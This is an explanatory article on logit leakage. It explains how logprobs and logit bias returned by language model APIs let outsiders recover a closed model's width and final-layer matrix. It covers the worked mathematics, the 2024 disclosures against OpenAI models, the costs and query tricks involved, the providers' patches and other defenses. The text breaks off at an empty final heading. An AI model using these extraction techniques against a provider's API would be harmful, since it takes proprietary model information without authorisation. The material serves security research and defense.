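# Logit leakage from language model APIs: security flaw or means of accountability

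## What a language model API returns and what it keeps back

Logit leakage is the disclosure of facts about a closed language model through the scores that its owner lets customers see. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to their models through an API (application programming interface). A customer's software sends text to an endpoint, an address where the company offers one named model, and receives the model's continuation. The model is closed because its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, stay on machines that outsiders cannot inspect. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run.

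Many APIs have returned text and, on request, some of the probabilities behind each word, as a convenience for developers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used such probabilities to recover internal dimensions of OpenAI models that the company had never published. Carlini and colleagues treated the result as an attack, while Finlayson and colleagues also saw a use for it, since the same probabilities can help a customer check which model a company is serving.

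### From prompt to token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. When a user sends the prompt "The soup is too", a neural network, usually a transformer, processes its tokens and ends with a single list of numbers, the vector $h$. The length of that list, $d$, is the model's hidden dimension, or width.

The model then computes a logit, or raw score as the possible next token, for every token in the vocabulary. Its final layer is a matrix $W$ with one row per token and $d$ columns. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in that token's row by the matching number in $h$ and adds up the products. In matrix notation, the list of logits is $\ell = Wh$.

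A tiny model might have a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, "hot", "cold" and "salty". If $h$ is (1, 2) for this prompt and the row for "hot" is (0, 1), the logit for "hot" is 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2. A row of (1, 0) gives "cold" a logit of 1, and a row of (2, −1) gives "salty" a logit of 0. In real models the vocabulary is many times larger than the width. Carlini and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA models, which have widths from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and they put GPT-4's vocabulary at about 100,000. The final layer of the narrowest LLaMA holds 32,000 × 4,096 numbers, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2 percent of the model's seven billion parameters.

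A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

A logprob is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. It is 0 for a token with probability 1 and more negative for less likely tokens. The logprobs for the soup example are as follows.

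| Token | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability | Logprob | Logit plus 5 | Probability after adding 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 7.389 | 66.5% | −0.408 | 7 | 66.5% |
| cold | 1 | 2.718 | 24.5% | −1.408 | 6 | 24.5% |
| salty | 0 | 1.000 | 9.0% | −2.408 | 5 | 9.0% |

Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Since $e^{\ell+5} = e^5 \cdot e^\ell$, the addition multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, about 148, which cancels. Finlayson and colleagues picture this as a set of parallel diagonal lines. Logit lists that differ only by a constant lie on the same line, and softmax maps the whole line to a single set of probabilities. Logprobs preserve the gaps between logits. "Hot" and "cold" are exactly 1 apart in both the logit and logprob columns, so anyone who sees the logprobs can tell how far apart the logits are, but not their actual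 values.

In the last step, sampling, the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities ("hot" about two times in three), appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one. Because the draw is random, the same model can answer the same prompt in different words. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API also returned slightly different probabilities for identical requests, perhaps because several copies of the model were running on different hardware. An outsider checking whether a model has changed has to allow for both kinds of variation.

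### What customers can see and set

The simplest APIs return only text. Others also return the logprob of each token the model wrote and the logprobs of the most probable candidates at that position. A "top-k" list contains only the k most probable tokens, so a top-2 response for the soup example would contain −0.408 for "hot" and −1.408 for "cold". An API could also rank the tokens by probability without returning any numbers.

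Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose API returned the complete list of logits. Finlayson and colleagues offer two likely explanations. A complete list is a lot of data to send, with around 100,000 entries for every output token in OpenAI's case. It is also useful to anyone who wants to distill the model, that is, train another model to imitate it.

Developers can use logprobs to decide which of a model's answers a person should check. In OpenAI's tutorial *Using logprobs* (2023), a model sorts news headlines into Technology, Politics, Sports and Art. It gave "Art" 97.23 percent and "Sports" 1.39 percent for a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, and gave its top label practically 100 percent for two plainer headlines. A developer can automatically accept answers above some threshold and send the others to a person. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*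 (Dong, 2025) recommends a similar test for Google's models, flagging a case for human review when the top two logprobs are close together. A model can be confident and wrong, so neither test guarantees a correct answer.

Customers can also send settings that act on the logits. Temperature divides every logit before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "hot" rises from 66.5 to 86.7 percent, and at 2 it falls to 50.6 percent. Logit bias lets the customer add a number to the logits of chosen tokens. A bias of 3 on "salty" raises its logit from 0 to 3 and its probability from 9.0 to 66.5 percent. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's APIs, gives the allowed range as −100 to 100. A bias of −100 in effect bans a token, and a bias of 100 in effect forces it.

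Such a setting is useful in the headline sorter. For a headline about a mayor, the runner-up to "Politics" was "Polit", a fragment that isn't a category and had a probability of only about one in nine million. A developer can almost rule out such fragments by adding 100 to the logit of the first token of each category name. Every category gets the same addition, so their odds relative to one another don't change.

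Many of the newest models no longer offer these features. OpenAI's reference page still describes up to 20 top logprobs per position, up from 5 in the 2023 tutorial. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and logprob settings unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which makes the model answer without first reasoning in hidden tokens. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept "none", so they return no logprobs, but the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna accept it. The later GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept "none" either, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models.

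Anthropic is stricter. Developers can use software written for OpenAI's API with Anthropic's models, but the service ignores any request for logprobs or logit bias, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Claude models from version 4.7 on also reject a temperature below 1. Google introduced logprobs for Gemini 2.5 on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, with up to 20 candidates per position, but the 3.X models lack them. When J_Kvt asked about their absence on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a reply called it "WAI", short for working as intended. The reply gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the leak was a factor.

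### What providers withhold, and why

Companies that offer closed models keep back more than the parameters. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the computing power used in training, and how the training data was put together. Google also withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2. Carlini and colleagues trace this secrecy to two reasons that OpenAI gave in the GPT-4 report, "the competitive landscape" and the "safety implications of large-scale models". The competitive reason is that these models are expensive to train, and a rival who knows the design can avoid some of the expense. The safety reason is that a model is thought to be easier to attack when more is known about it.

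A model's width is a small item on that list, but it gives some information about the other items, because wider models tend to have more parameters in total.

Providers now withhold some of the model's output as well. Reasoning models write long intermediate notes before they answer. OpenAI bills customers for the tokens in these notes but offers only a summary of them. A customer's software can send the notes back in encrypted form to continue a conversation, but OpenAI's API discards them if the customer switches to another family of models or another organization. OpenAI calls this "one of our safeguards against distillation". Distillation means training one model to imitate another, which can be done without the original model's parameters.

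### Who wants to check, and what they can establish

The provider is the company that offers the model. Customers can buy from it directly, but they often go through a reseller. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* describes an Anthropic model offered on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, and Poe's *Create message (Anthropic)* describes how subscribers to the chat platform Poe can reach Claude models through Poe's own endpoint. Poe states that it passes requests on to the provider "with minimal transformation", and customers mostly have to trust that it does. Open-weight models can have even more sellers, since any firm with suitable hardware can host one and charge for it.

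Researchers probe these services from outside, often with only the access a paying customer has. A regulator might need to know whether the model a company sells is the one it submitted for safety testing.

Customers start with what the seller tells them. Each response from OpenAI's API includes a field that names the model, and it may include a "system fingerprint", now deprecated, that represents the configuration behind the endpoint. These labels are useful, but the provider writes them, and a reseller could change them. Independent evidence has to come from the model's behavior, and how much is enough depends on the question being asked.

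A **consistency check** tests whether an endpoint still serves the same model as before. Suppose a travel company has tuned the prompts for its booking assistant, and the assistant later starts getting dates wrong. Either the provider has changed the model or something has broken in the company's own code. To find out which, the company can resend prompts whose results it recorded earlier and compare. It needs no outside help and doesn't need to know what the model is. Finlayson and colleagues want customers to be able to catch unannounced updates, among other provider behaviors. The check can't detect that an endpoint has served the wrong model since the first day.

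An **identity check** tests whether an endpoint serves the advertised model. For example, a student pays a cheap host for a large open-weight model and suspects that it is serving a smaller one. To check, she needs a reference copy she trusts, rather than her own earlier records. Because the model is open-weight, she can download the parameters and run them on her own machine or a rented one.

The public has no such copy of a closed model. A customer can still compare Claude as Poe sells it with Claude on Anthropic's own endpoint, but a match identifies the model only for someone who already trusts Anthropic's endpoint, since the public has nothing to check that endpoint against. A mismatch would also need careful interpretation, because substitution can be legitimate. *Create a Message*, Anthropic's API reference, describes an opt-in setting that lets a substitute model answer when the requested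 one declines for policy reasons.

**Attribution** means identifying which model produced a given output. For example, a start-up might advertise a chatbot as its own, while the developers of an open-weight model suspect that it is their model under a new name, in violation of the license. They can compare the chatbot's outputs with those of their own model and of other candidates. How well this works depends heavily on what they can see. Finlayson and colleagues attribute outputs using the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary at a single position, which is far more information than a line of text contains. The result also depends on the list of candidates, because a method that always picks the closest match will pick one of them even when the true source is not on the list.

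## How token scores reveal the final layer

A customer who collects enough token scores can work out a model's width and most of its final layer, although the API returns neither. The final layer $W$ turns the $d$ numbers in $h$ into $v$ logits, one per token in the vocabulary. Because $v$ is far larger than $d$, the logits can't vary independently, and the relations among them reveal most of $W$.

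### The model image

The table shows the final layer of an example model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and the model's logits for three prompts.

| Token | Row of $W$ | Prompt 1, $h$ = (2, 1) | Prompt 2, $h$ = (1, 3) | Prompt 3, $h$ = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | −2 |

The row for token 3 is the sum of the rows for tokens 1 and 2, so its logit is the sum of their logits, whatever the prompt. Similarly, the logit of token 4 is always the logit of token 1 minus that of token 2. The list of logits for the third prompt equals −0.4 times the first prompt's list plus 0.8 times the second's. For token 3, that gives −0.4 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 2. Each list has four scores, but together the three lists span only two dimensions.

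This holds for any model with a final layer of this kind, and the proof takes two lines. Write $w_1, \dots, w_d$ for the columns of $W$. Then

$$\ell = Wh = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + \dots + h_d w_d$$

Every logit list is a weighted sum of the same $d$ columns, so all the lists lie in a subspace of at most $d$ dimensions.

Finlayson and colleagues call this subspace the **model image**. For a model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, it would be a plane through the origin of three-dimensional space. Each prompt gives a point on the plane, but the plane depends only on $W$. The model image has exactly $d$ dimensions unless some column of $W$ is a weighted sum of the others, which is very unlikely in a trained model.

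Any $d$ independent logit lists describe the whole image, because every other list is a weighted sum of them. Once the image is known, a few scores from a new list determine the rest. In the example, if a new prompt gives tokens 1 and 2 logits of 5 and 1, someone who knows the image can calculate that the other two tokens have logits of 6 and 4. For Pythia-70M, a small open-weight model with a width of 512 and about 50,000 tokens, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this reduces the number of scores to request by a factor of about 100.

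### From logits to logprobs

APIs return logprobs, which are logits shifted by a constant:

$$y_i = \ell_i - \log \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$$

The subtracted term is the same for every token but differs from prompt to prompt. In the example it is 3.494 for the first prompt, 4.351 for the second and 2.767 for the third. These shifts break the linear relation between the lists. If an outsider combines the first two lists of logprobs with the weights −0.4 and 0.8, the result differs from the third list by 0.684 at every token. Counting dimensions at this point would give three instead of the correct two.

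The remedy is to centre each list, which means subtracting its own average from every entry. The constant shift changes the average by the same amount as it changes each entry, so it cancels:

$$y_i - \bar{y} = \ell_i - \bar{\ell}$$

Centred logprobs are thus identical to centred logits. In the example, the three centred lists are (0.25, −0.75, 1.25, −0.75), (−0.5, 1.5, 2.5, −3.5) and (−0.5, 1.5, 1.5, −2.5). The third is again −0.4 times the first plus 0.8 times the second.

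Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, write centring as multiplication by the matrix $C = I - \frac{1}{v}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the centred output is $CWh$. The matrix $CW$ still has only $d$ columns, so the two-line proof applies to it unchanged. Strictly, an outsider recovers the image of $CW$ rather than the image of $W$. The difference doesn't affect the model's behavior, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged.

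An outsider can also subtract the logprob of one fixed token instead of the average. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses this version to compress a model's outputs, in order to reconstruct hidden prompts from them. The difference between two logprobs at the same position is $(W_i - W_R)\,h$, where $W_i$ and $W_R$ are the rows for token $i$ and the fixed token $R$. This is linear in $h$, so $d + 1$ logprobs can contain all the information in $h$, though in unknown coordinates. Because the rows for some tokens are almost redundant, Nazir and colleagues got better results from $d + 100$ tokens chosen at random.

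### Counting dimensions with singular values

An outsider who doesn't know $d$ can find it by sending many different prompts, stacking the centred outputs as columns of a matrix $Q$, and computing the rank of $Q$, which is its number of linearly independent columns. If the vectors $h$ for all the prompts form the columns of a matrix $H$, then $Q = CWH$, so the rank of $Q$ can't exceed $d$. It equals $d$ once the prompts produce $d$ linearly independent vectors $h$.

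The usual tool for this is the singular value decomposition. It finds a series of perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how far the stacked lists extend along it. If none of the lists extend along a direction, its singular value is zero. For the three logit lists in the example, the singular values are 6.98, 2.88 and 0. Two are nonzero, so the width is 2.

With real models, the remaining singular values are small but not zero, because computers round the numbers they store. Production models often use 16 bits or fewer per number, so the outputs lie very close to the image but not exactly in it. In the example, changing the last entry of the third list from −2 to −1.99 raises the third singular value from 0 to about 0.0043. Carlini and colleagues therefore look for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. In the changed example, the ratio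 is 2.4 between the first and second values and about 670 between the second and third, so the count stops at 2.

This works well even with a fair amount of noise. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) reports results for an artificial model with a width of 64. With almost no rounding, the values drop by fourteen orders of magnitude after the 64th. Khilar then added random noise to the logits, which were roughly unit size. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 shrank the drop to a factor of about 25,000. With noise as large as the logits themselves, the drop was only a factor of 2.6, but the largest ratio still came after the 64th value.

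Rounding the model's parameters more coarsely also does little to hide its width. Carlini and colleagues ran LLaMA 7B with 16, 8 and 4 bits per parameter, and found the same width from the same number of queries each time.

The outsider can use scores for somewhat more than $d$ tokens instead of the whole vocabulary, provided the rows of $W$ for those tokens span all $d$ dimensions. In the example, tokens 1, 2 and 3 are enough to give the right answer.

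### Recovering the matrix, in unknown coordinates

The stacked outputs contain more than the width. Take the first two logit lists in the example as the columns of a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = W \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The outsider sees the left side, which is $W$ multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. In general, they obtain $\tilde{W} = WG$, where $G$ is an unknown invertible $d \times d$ matrix. Carlini and colleagues also use the singular value decomposition for this step. They use more prompts than necessary because the extra data average out some of the rounding error.

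The outputs alone can't settle what $G$ is. For any invertible $G$,

$$Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$$

so a different final layer, fed correspondingly different vectors, produces the same logits. For example, a final layer with rows (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 0) gives the same first list as before, (2, 1, 3, 1), if the vector for the first prompt is (1, 1) instead of (2, 1). The other two prompts work in the same way.

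Carlini and colleagues prove that the rest of the network can't rule out all of these alternatives. In a transformer without normalization, someone could change the weights of the earlier layers so that they produce $G^{-1}h$ instead of $h$, with no visible effect on any output. Nearly all current models have normalization, a step that rescales the internal vector to a standard length. Stretching the coordinates would interfere with that step, but rotating them would not, so some uncertainty about rotation remains however many queries the outsider sends.

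In principle, an outsider can narrow $G$ down to a rotation or reflection, because normalization also confines the outputs to a high-dimensional ellipse within the image. But the computation grows with the sixth power of the width, and Carlini and colleagues demonstrated it only on a model with 14 million parameters. They also suggest that coarse rounding of the weights might help an outsider find $G$. If the model stores each weight in 4 or 8 bits, only one choice of $G$ should give a matrix whose entries are all permitted values. Finding it is computationally hard in general, though particular cases might be easier.

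An outsider who doesn't know $G$ still learns much about $W$. For LLaMA 7B, $G$ has 16.8 million entries, so not knowing it leaves about 13 percent of the degrees of freedom in $W$ undetermined. The recovered matrix also has exactly the same image as $W$, and the image is the part useful for recognizing a model.

### Tests on open models

Both research groups checked the method on open-weight models, whose widths are public. Finlayson and colleagues used Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024 and collected each output from a different single-token prompt. For every model, the singular values dropped at exactly the true width.

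Carlini and colleagues tested six larger or older models. In the table, the error in $W$ is the root mean square difference between the recovered and true entries.

| Model | True width | Measured width | Error in $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 0.00004 |
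| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 0.00005 |

To calculate the error, the researchers first chose the $G$ that brought the recovered matrix closest to the true one. This step is part of evaluating the method, and an attacker couldn't do it because it requires the true $W$. Random weights differ from the real ones by about 0.02, and the recovered matrices are 33 to 670 times closer.

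GPT-2 Small is the only model whose width the singular value test clearly got wrong. Carlini and colleagues ran the model on 10,000 queries and examined the vectors $h$ directly. At ordinary precision, the vectors spanned only 757 of the model's 768 dimensions. At 64-bit precision, all 768 appeared, but a dozen or so were far weaker than the rest. Khilar reproduced the effect in the artificial model by confining its vectors to a smaller subspace. The test therefore measures how many dimensions a model effectively uses, which is usually but not always the number its designers chose.

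The two results that fall short by one are within the margin of error. In a blog post about their paper, Carlini and colleagues attribute the missing dimension of Pythia 1.4B to normalization. LayerNorm, one of the two common types, subtracts the average of the $d$ numbers in the vector, which removes a dimension. That can't be the full explanation, because LayerNorm then usually adds a learned constant, called a bias, which restores the dimension. Pythia 6.9B also showed no loss. Perhaps the bias in Pythia 1.4B is so small that the last singular value can't be distinguished from rounding error.

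The same effect reveals which type of normalization a model uses. Subtracting the average output over all prompts cancels the bias. The singular value at position $d$ then collapses if the model uses LayerNorm, but not if it uses RMSNorm, the other common type, because RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean of its input. Carlini and colleagues used this test to distinguish the GPT-2 and Pythia models from the LLaMA models. The test also produced no false positive on Gopher-7B, where the combination of RMSNorm and biases might have caused one.

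### Reaching scores outside the top k

These tests used complete lists of scores, which commercial APIs did not return. But a customer could push any token into the top-k list with logit bias, read its logprob, and correct for the bias.

The correction needs a reference token $R$ that stays in the list without any bias, normally the most probable token. Let $z_i$ and $z_R$ be the original logits, and add a bias $B$ to token $i$. The API then returns

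$$y_i = z_i + B - \log Z, \qquad y_R = z_R - \log Z$$

where $Z$ is the new softmax total. Nobody outside knows $Z$, but it is the same in both expressions. Subtracting the first from the second removes it and leaves $y_R - y_i = z_R - z_i - B$. Therefore

$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

In the soup example, a top-2 list leaves out "salty". Adding a bias of 3 to the logit of "salty" moves it to the top with a logprob of −0.408, and "hot" comes second with −1.408. The identity gives −1.408 + 0.408 + 3 = 2, which is the true gap between the logits of "hot" (2) and "salty" (0). Carlini and colleagues print the identity with $-B$ instead of $+B$, which would give −4. The equivalent formula in the 2024 paper by Finlayson and colleagues has the right sign.

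With a top-5 list, each call compares four tokens with the reference, so recovering every logit relative to $z_R$ takes 25,000 calls per prompt for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. An outsider can set $z_R$ to 0 and centre the list as before. Carlini and colleagues found that logits recovered this way matched the true ones to an average of 23 bits, or about one part in eight million. Both groups then used logit bias on OpenAI's commercial models.

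Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that a complete ranking of the vocabulary reveals the final layer approximately, even without numerical scores.

### Why the method stops at one layer

An outsider who has recovered $W$ in unknown coordinates can also compute $h$ in unknown coordinates for any prompt. Repeating the procedure on $h$ doesn't recover the previous layer, because the procedure requires a linear map, one that only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds up the results. The earlier parts of a transformer also include nonlinear steps.

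A single nonlinear step can make the count of dimensions wrong. Suppose a layer takes one number $s$ and returns the pair $(s, s^2)$. Inputs of 1 and 2 give (1, 1) and (2, 4). Neither pair is a multiple of the other, so the singular value test finds two dimensions, even though a single number determines each output. The outputs lie on a curve, but the test measures only the dimension of the flat space that contains the curve.

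Khilar built a somewhat more realistic case, in which the inputs varied in 8 dimensions and passed through a nonlinear block before reaching a final layer of width 64. The singular values gave an estimate of 40 dimensions, with no sign of error. Khilar got an estimate of 7 to 8 by examining small neighborhoods of the recovered vectors, where a curved surface looks nearly flat. An outsider can therefore learn something about the block below the final layer, though a dimension count is much less information than a weight matrix.

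Other methods can recover nonlinear parts of a transformer if the attacker has better access. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, attacked feed-forward blocks, which consist of two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them. They sent chosen vectors into a block and measured how its raw output curved as they made small changes to the input. With 8,193 queries to a block in a small image model, they recovered the directions of the weights in its first layer with an average cosine similarity above 0.91, where 1 is perfect. API customers can't do this because they can send only tokens and see only the final scores.

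Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, can be easy to recover under similar conditions. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a single attention head that takes a sequence of vectors and returns one number. When the sequence has length two, the softmax inside the head reduces to a simple function that an attacker can invert. Each query then gives one linear equation in the unknown weights, and a number of queries proportional to $d^2$ determines them all. Real models have many heads in each layer. In that case, different sets of weights can produce the same outputs for every possible input, so without further assumptions no number of queries can tell them apart.

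Khilar argues that the same problem affects feed-forward blocks when an attacker sees only the recovered vectors $h$. In the artificial model, the inputs used 8 of 64 available directions, so weights that act only on the other 56 never affected an output. This left 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom in the block's first matrix undetermined. That proportion follows from the choice of 8 and 64, and a production model given varied text may use far more of its directions. Carlini and colleagues are less definite about the limit, saying they see no obvious way to extend their method to a second layer but inviting others to try.

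## The 2024 disclosures and the providers' patches

Carlini and colleagues discovered their method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it. In October 2023 they realized that it would work on the APIs behind products such as ChatGPT, which returned logprobs and accepted a logit bias. They built a working version in November and notified every service they knew to be vulnerable in December. They also notified several popular services that were safe from this method, in case a variant worked there.

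Security researchers usually give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Google changed its API after that period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. The paper came out later that month. One of its fourteen authors, Eric Wallace, worked at OpenAI, and many of the others worked at Google DeepMind.

Finlayson and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, had independently found the same leak. They queried OpenAI's API between February 1 and 19, about two weeks before the patch, and their paper appeared within days of the one by Carlini and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues saw this coincidence as a reason to publish, because if two groups could find such a simple attack at the same time, malicious actors would probably find it too.

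### What the researchers recovered from OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission to attack five of its models, and they deleted the data afterward. The method also applied to GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, but they reported no measurements of either.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
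| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. Carlini and colleagues published the first three because OpenAI had deprecated those models. They withheld the two gpt-3.5-turbo widths at the company's request.

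The researchers recovered the complete final layer only for ada and babbage, with errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007 after correcting for the unknown matrix $G$. They did not extract it from the other three models, "to preserve security of the weights", and instead estimated what doing so would cost. One sentence in the paper states that the full attack worked on all five models, but the notes to the results contradict this. The abstract's figure of $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo matches the estimate for the instruct version. The estimate for the 1106 version is four times as high.

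Recovering the final layer takes more queries than finding the model's width because it requires scores for the whole vocabulary. For ada, finding the width took fewer than 2 million queries and recovering the layer took fewer than 20 million.

Millions of queries cost only a few dollars partly because the researchers found a way to get more logits from each one. A basic query consists of one prompt token and one output token, and reveals four logits. With gpt-3.5-turbo, the API added seven tokens of overhead, so each logit took 9/4 = 2.25 tokens. To reduce this, the researchers gave one token a large bias and four others a slightly smaller one. The model then wrote the first token over and over, while the other four stayed in the top-5 list. Each repetition lengthens the text, so the model computes a new vector $h$ and new logits. With ten repetitions, a query uses 18 tokens and reveals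 40 logits, or 0.45 tokens per logit.

Finlayson and colleagues worked on a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, 0125. The API's answers varied slightly between copies of the model, so they needed to know which copy had answered each request. They left the two most probable tokens unbiased. The gap between those two logprobs doesn't change when a customer biases other tokens, but it differs from copy to copy, so it identifies the copy. Those two tokens fill two places in the top-5 list, so each call returns logprobs for only three new tokens. With four copies and a vocabulary of 100,000, collecting the logprobs of every token from one copy takes about 133,000 calls on average.

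Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They reasoned that errors could only make the model's width look larger, since a corrupted output usually lies outside the space of outputs the model can produce and so adds a dimension. They inferred a width of 4,096 because designers traditionally make the width a power of two, and about 500 corrupted outputs would make 4,096 look like 4,600. Most known transformers with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about as many for each token. Its total could be much higher if it was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters at a time.

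The 4,096 figure is a guess that OpenAI has never publicly confirmed. Many models' widths are not powers of two, including babbage-002's 1,536 and two of the four LLaMA widths, 5,120 and 6,656. A width of 4,608 (36 × 128) would fit the observed drop without any corrupted outputs. OpenAI's private confirmation to Carlini and colleagues concerned other versions of the model, so it doesn't settle the question. Finlayson and colleagues themselves used 4,650, as an upper limit, for a cost calculation in their 2025 paper. Outsiders may never be able to repeat the measurement, since OpenAI announced that it would shut down version 1106 on September 28, 2026, and version 0125 on October 23.

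### How Google and OpenAI changed their APIs

According to Carlini and colleagues, both companies limited customers' use of logit bias and logprobs in the same query. This makes the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic did not need a patch because it had never offered logit bias.

OpenAI's customers worked out the details themselves in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. One user found that banned tokens still appeared in the list of top logprobs. Another dated the change to about March 4 and noticed that the API now returned up to 20 logprobs per position instead of 5. OpenAI had evidently started calculating the logprobs before adding the bias.

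In the soup example, a customer who gave "salty" a bias of 3 used to see it at the top of the list with a logprob of −0.408. After the patch, the list still shows "hot" at −0.408 and "cold" at −1.408, as if there were no bias, although the model now writes "salty" about two times in three. Customers can still use biases to influence the text, but they can no longer make an unlikely token appear in the list. The attack needs scores for at least $d$ tokens on each prompt, far more than the 20 in the list.

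OpenAI emailed some customers about the change but made no general announcement. One researcher had been asking a model who wrote certain essays, and using logit bias to read the probabilities of the permitted answers. When the code stopped working, the researcher found the explanation on the forum. The longer list partly makes up for the loss, since a plausible answer is usually among the top 20 tokens.

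OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining the logprob setting with one called "echo", though they could still use each separately. Together, the settings had returned logprobs for the prompt's tokens as well as the output's. This would have made the attack even cheaper, because one long prompt would have supplied scores at every position.

### Other defenses and what they cost

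Removing logit bias would be the simplest defense. Finlayson and colleagues agreed it would work, because they knew of no way to recover complete outputs without it. But developers use logit bias to keep output in a required format and to block unwanted words, and some researchers use it to imitate fine-tuning (further training) on models whose parameters they can't change.

A provider could keep part of this by replacing logit bias with a block-list, which lets customers ban tokens but not promote them. Carlini and colleagues expected a block-list to stop their attack, but a customer can still learn the order of the tokens by repeatedly banning the most probable one left.

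They also proposed allowing a query to use either logit bias or logprobs, but not both. The two companies did something close to this. Under this restriction, customers can no longer see how probable a token becomes after they bias it.

Shrinking the two settings is not enough. Suppose that an API returned only the logprob of the most probable token, and that the only bias it allowed was −1. If a customer lowers the logit of "salty" by 1, the probability of "hot" rises from 66.5 to 70.5 percent, because "salty" now takes a smaller share of the total. The size of the rise reveals the original probability of "salty". If $y$ and $y'$ are the logprobs of "hot" before and after the bias,

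$$p_{\text{salty}} = \frac{e^{\,y-y'} - 1}{e^{-1} - 1} = \frac{0.943 - 1}{0.368 - 1} = 0.090$$

which is the correct 9.0 percent. Carlini and colleagues found this version much less precise, since it relies on small differences. It recovered logits to about 6 bits, compared with 23 for the main attack. OpenAI's patch blocks it too, because the logprob of "hot" no longer responds to the bias.

A provider could also limit the number of biased queries per prompt. If each query returns five scores, 800 queries reveal at most 4,000, too few to measure a width of 4,096. But the provider can't base the limit on the model's real width, because the limit would then reveal the width. The provider would also have to record every customer's prompts. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, so the provider would have to pool these records across all customers, which is a serious privacy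 risk. The provider could instead use software to detect suspicious patterns of queries, but Carlini and colleagues note that attackers have often evaded such detectors in other areas of machine learning.

The remaining proposals change the model. One gives it false extra dimensions. After training, the provider adds columns to the final layer at right angles to the real ones and feeds them random numbers. The columns must be small enough not to affect the model's predictions noticeably, yet large enough to look real. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. Customers lose very little beyond some extra randomness in the logprobs. However, the real dimensions are still present in the outputs, so this method disguises the model's width but doesn't protect the final layer.

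A more thorough change would remove the bottleneck that causes the leak. The provider could split the final layer in two, with a nonlinear step between them, and make the intermediate vector longer than the vocabulary, so that the logits are no longer confined to $d$ dimensions. For a vocabulary of 100,000, though, the last matrix would need at least 10 billion numbers, compared with about 410 million for an ordinary final layer with a width of 4,096.

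Finlayson and colleagues point instead to existing designs without the bottleneck, such as models that read and write single bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, which is less than the model's width, so the logits can vary freely. These designs would also avoid some problems caused by large vocabularies. They are the most expensive defense on the list because they require training a new model.

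### Hiding the width with noise

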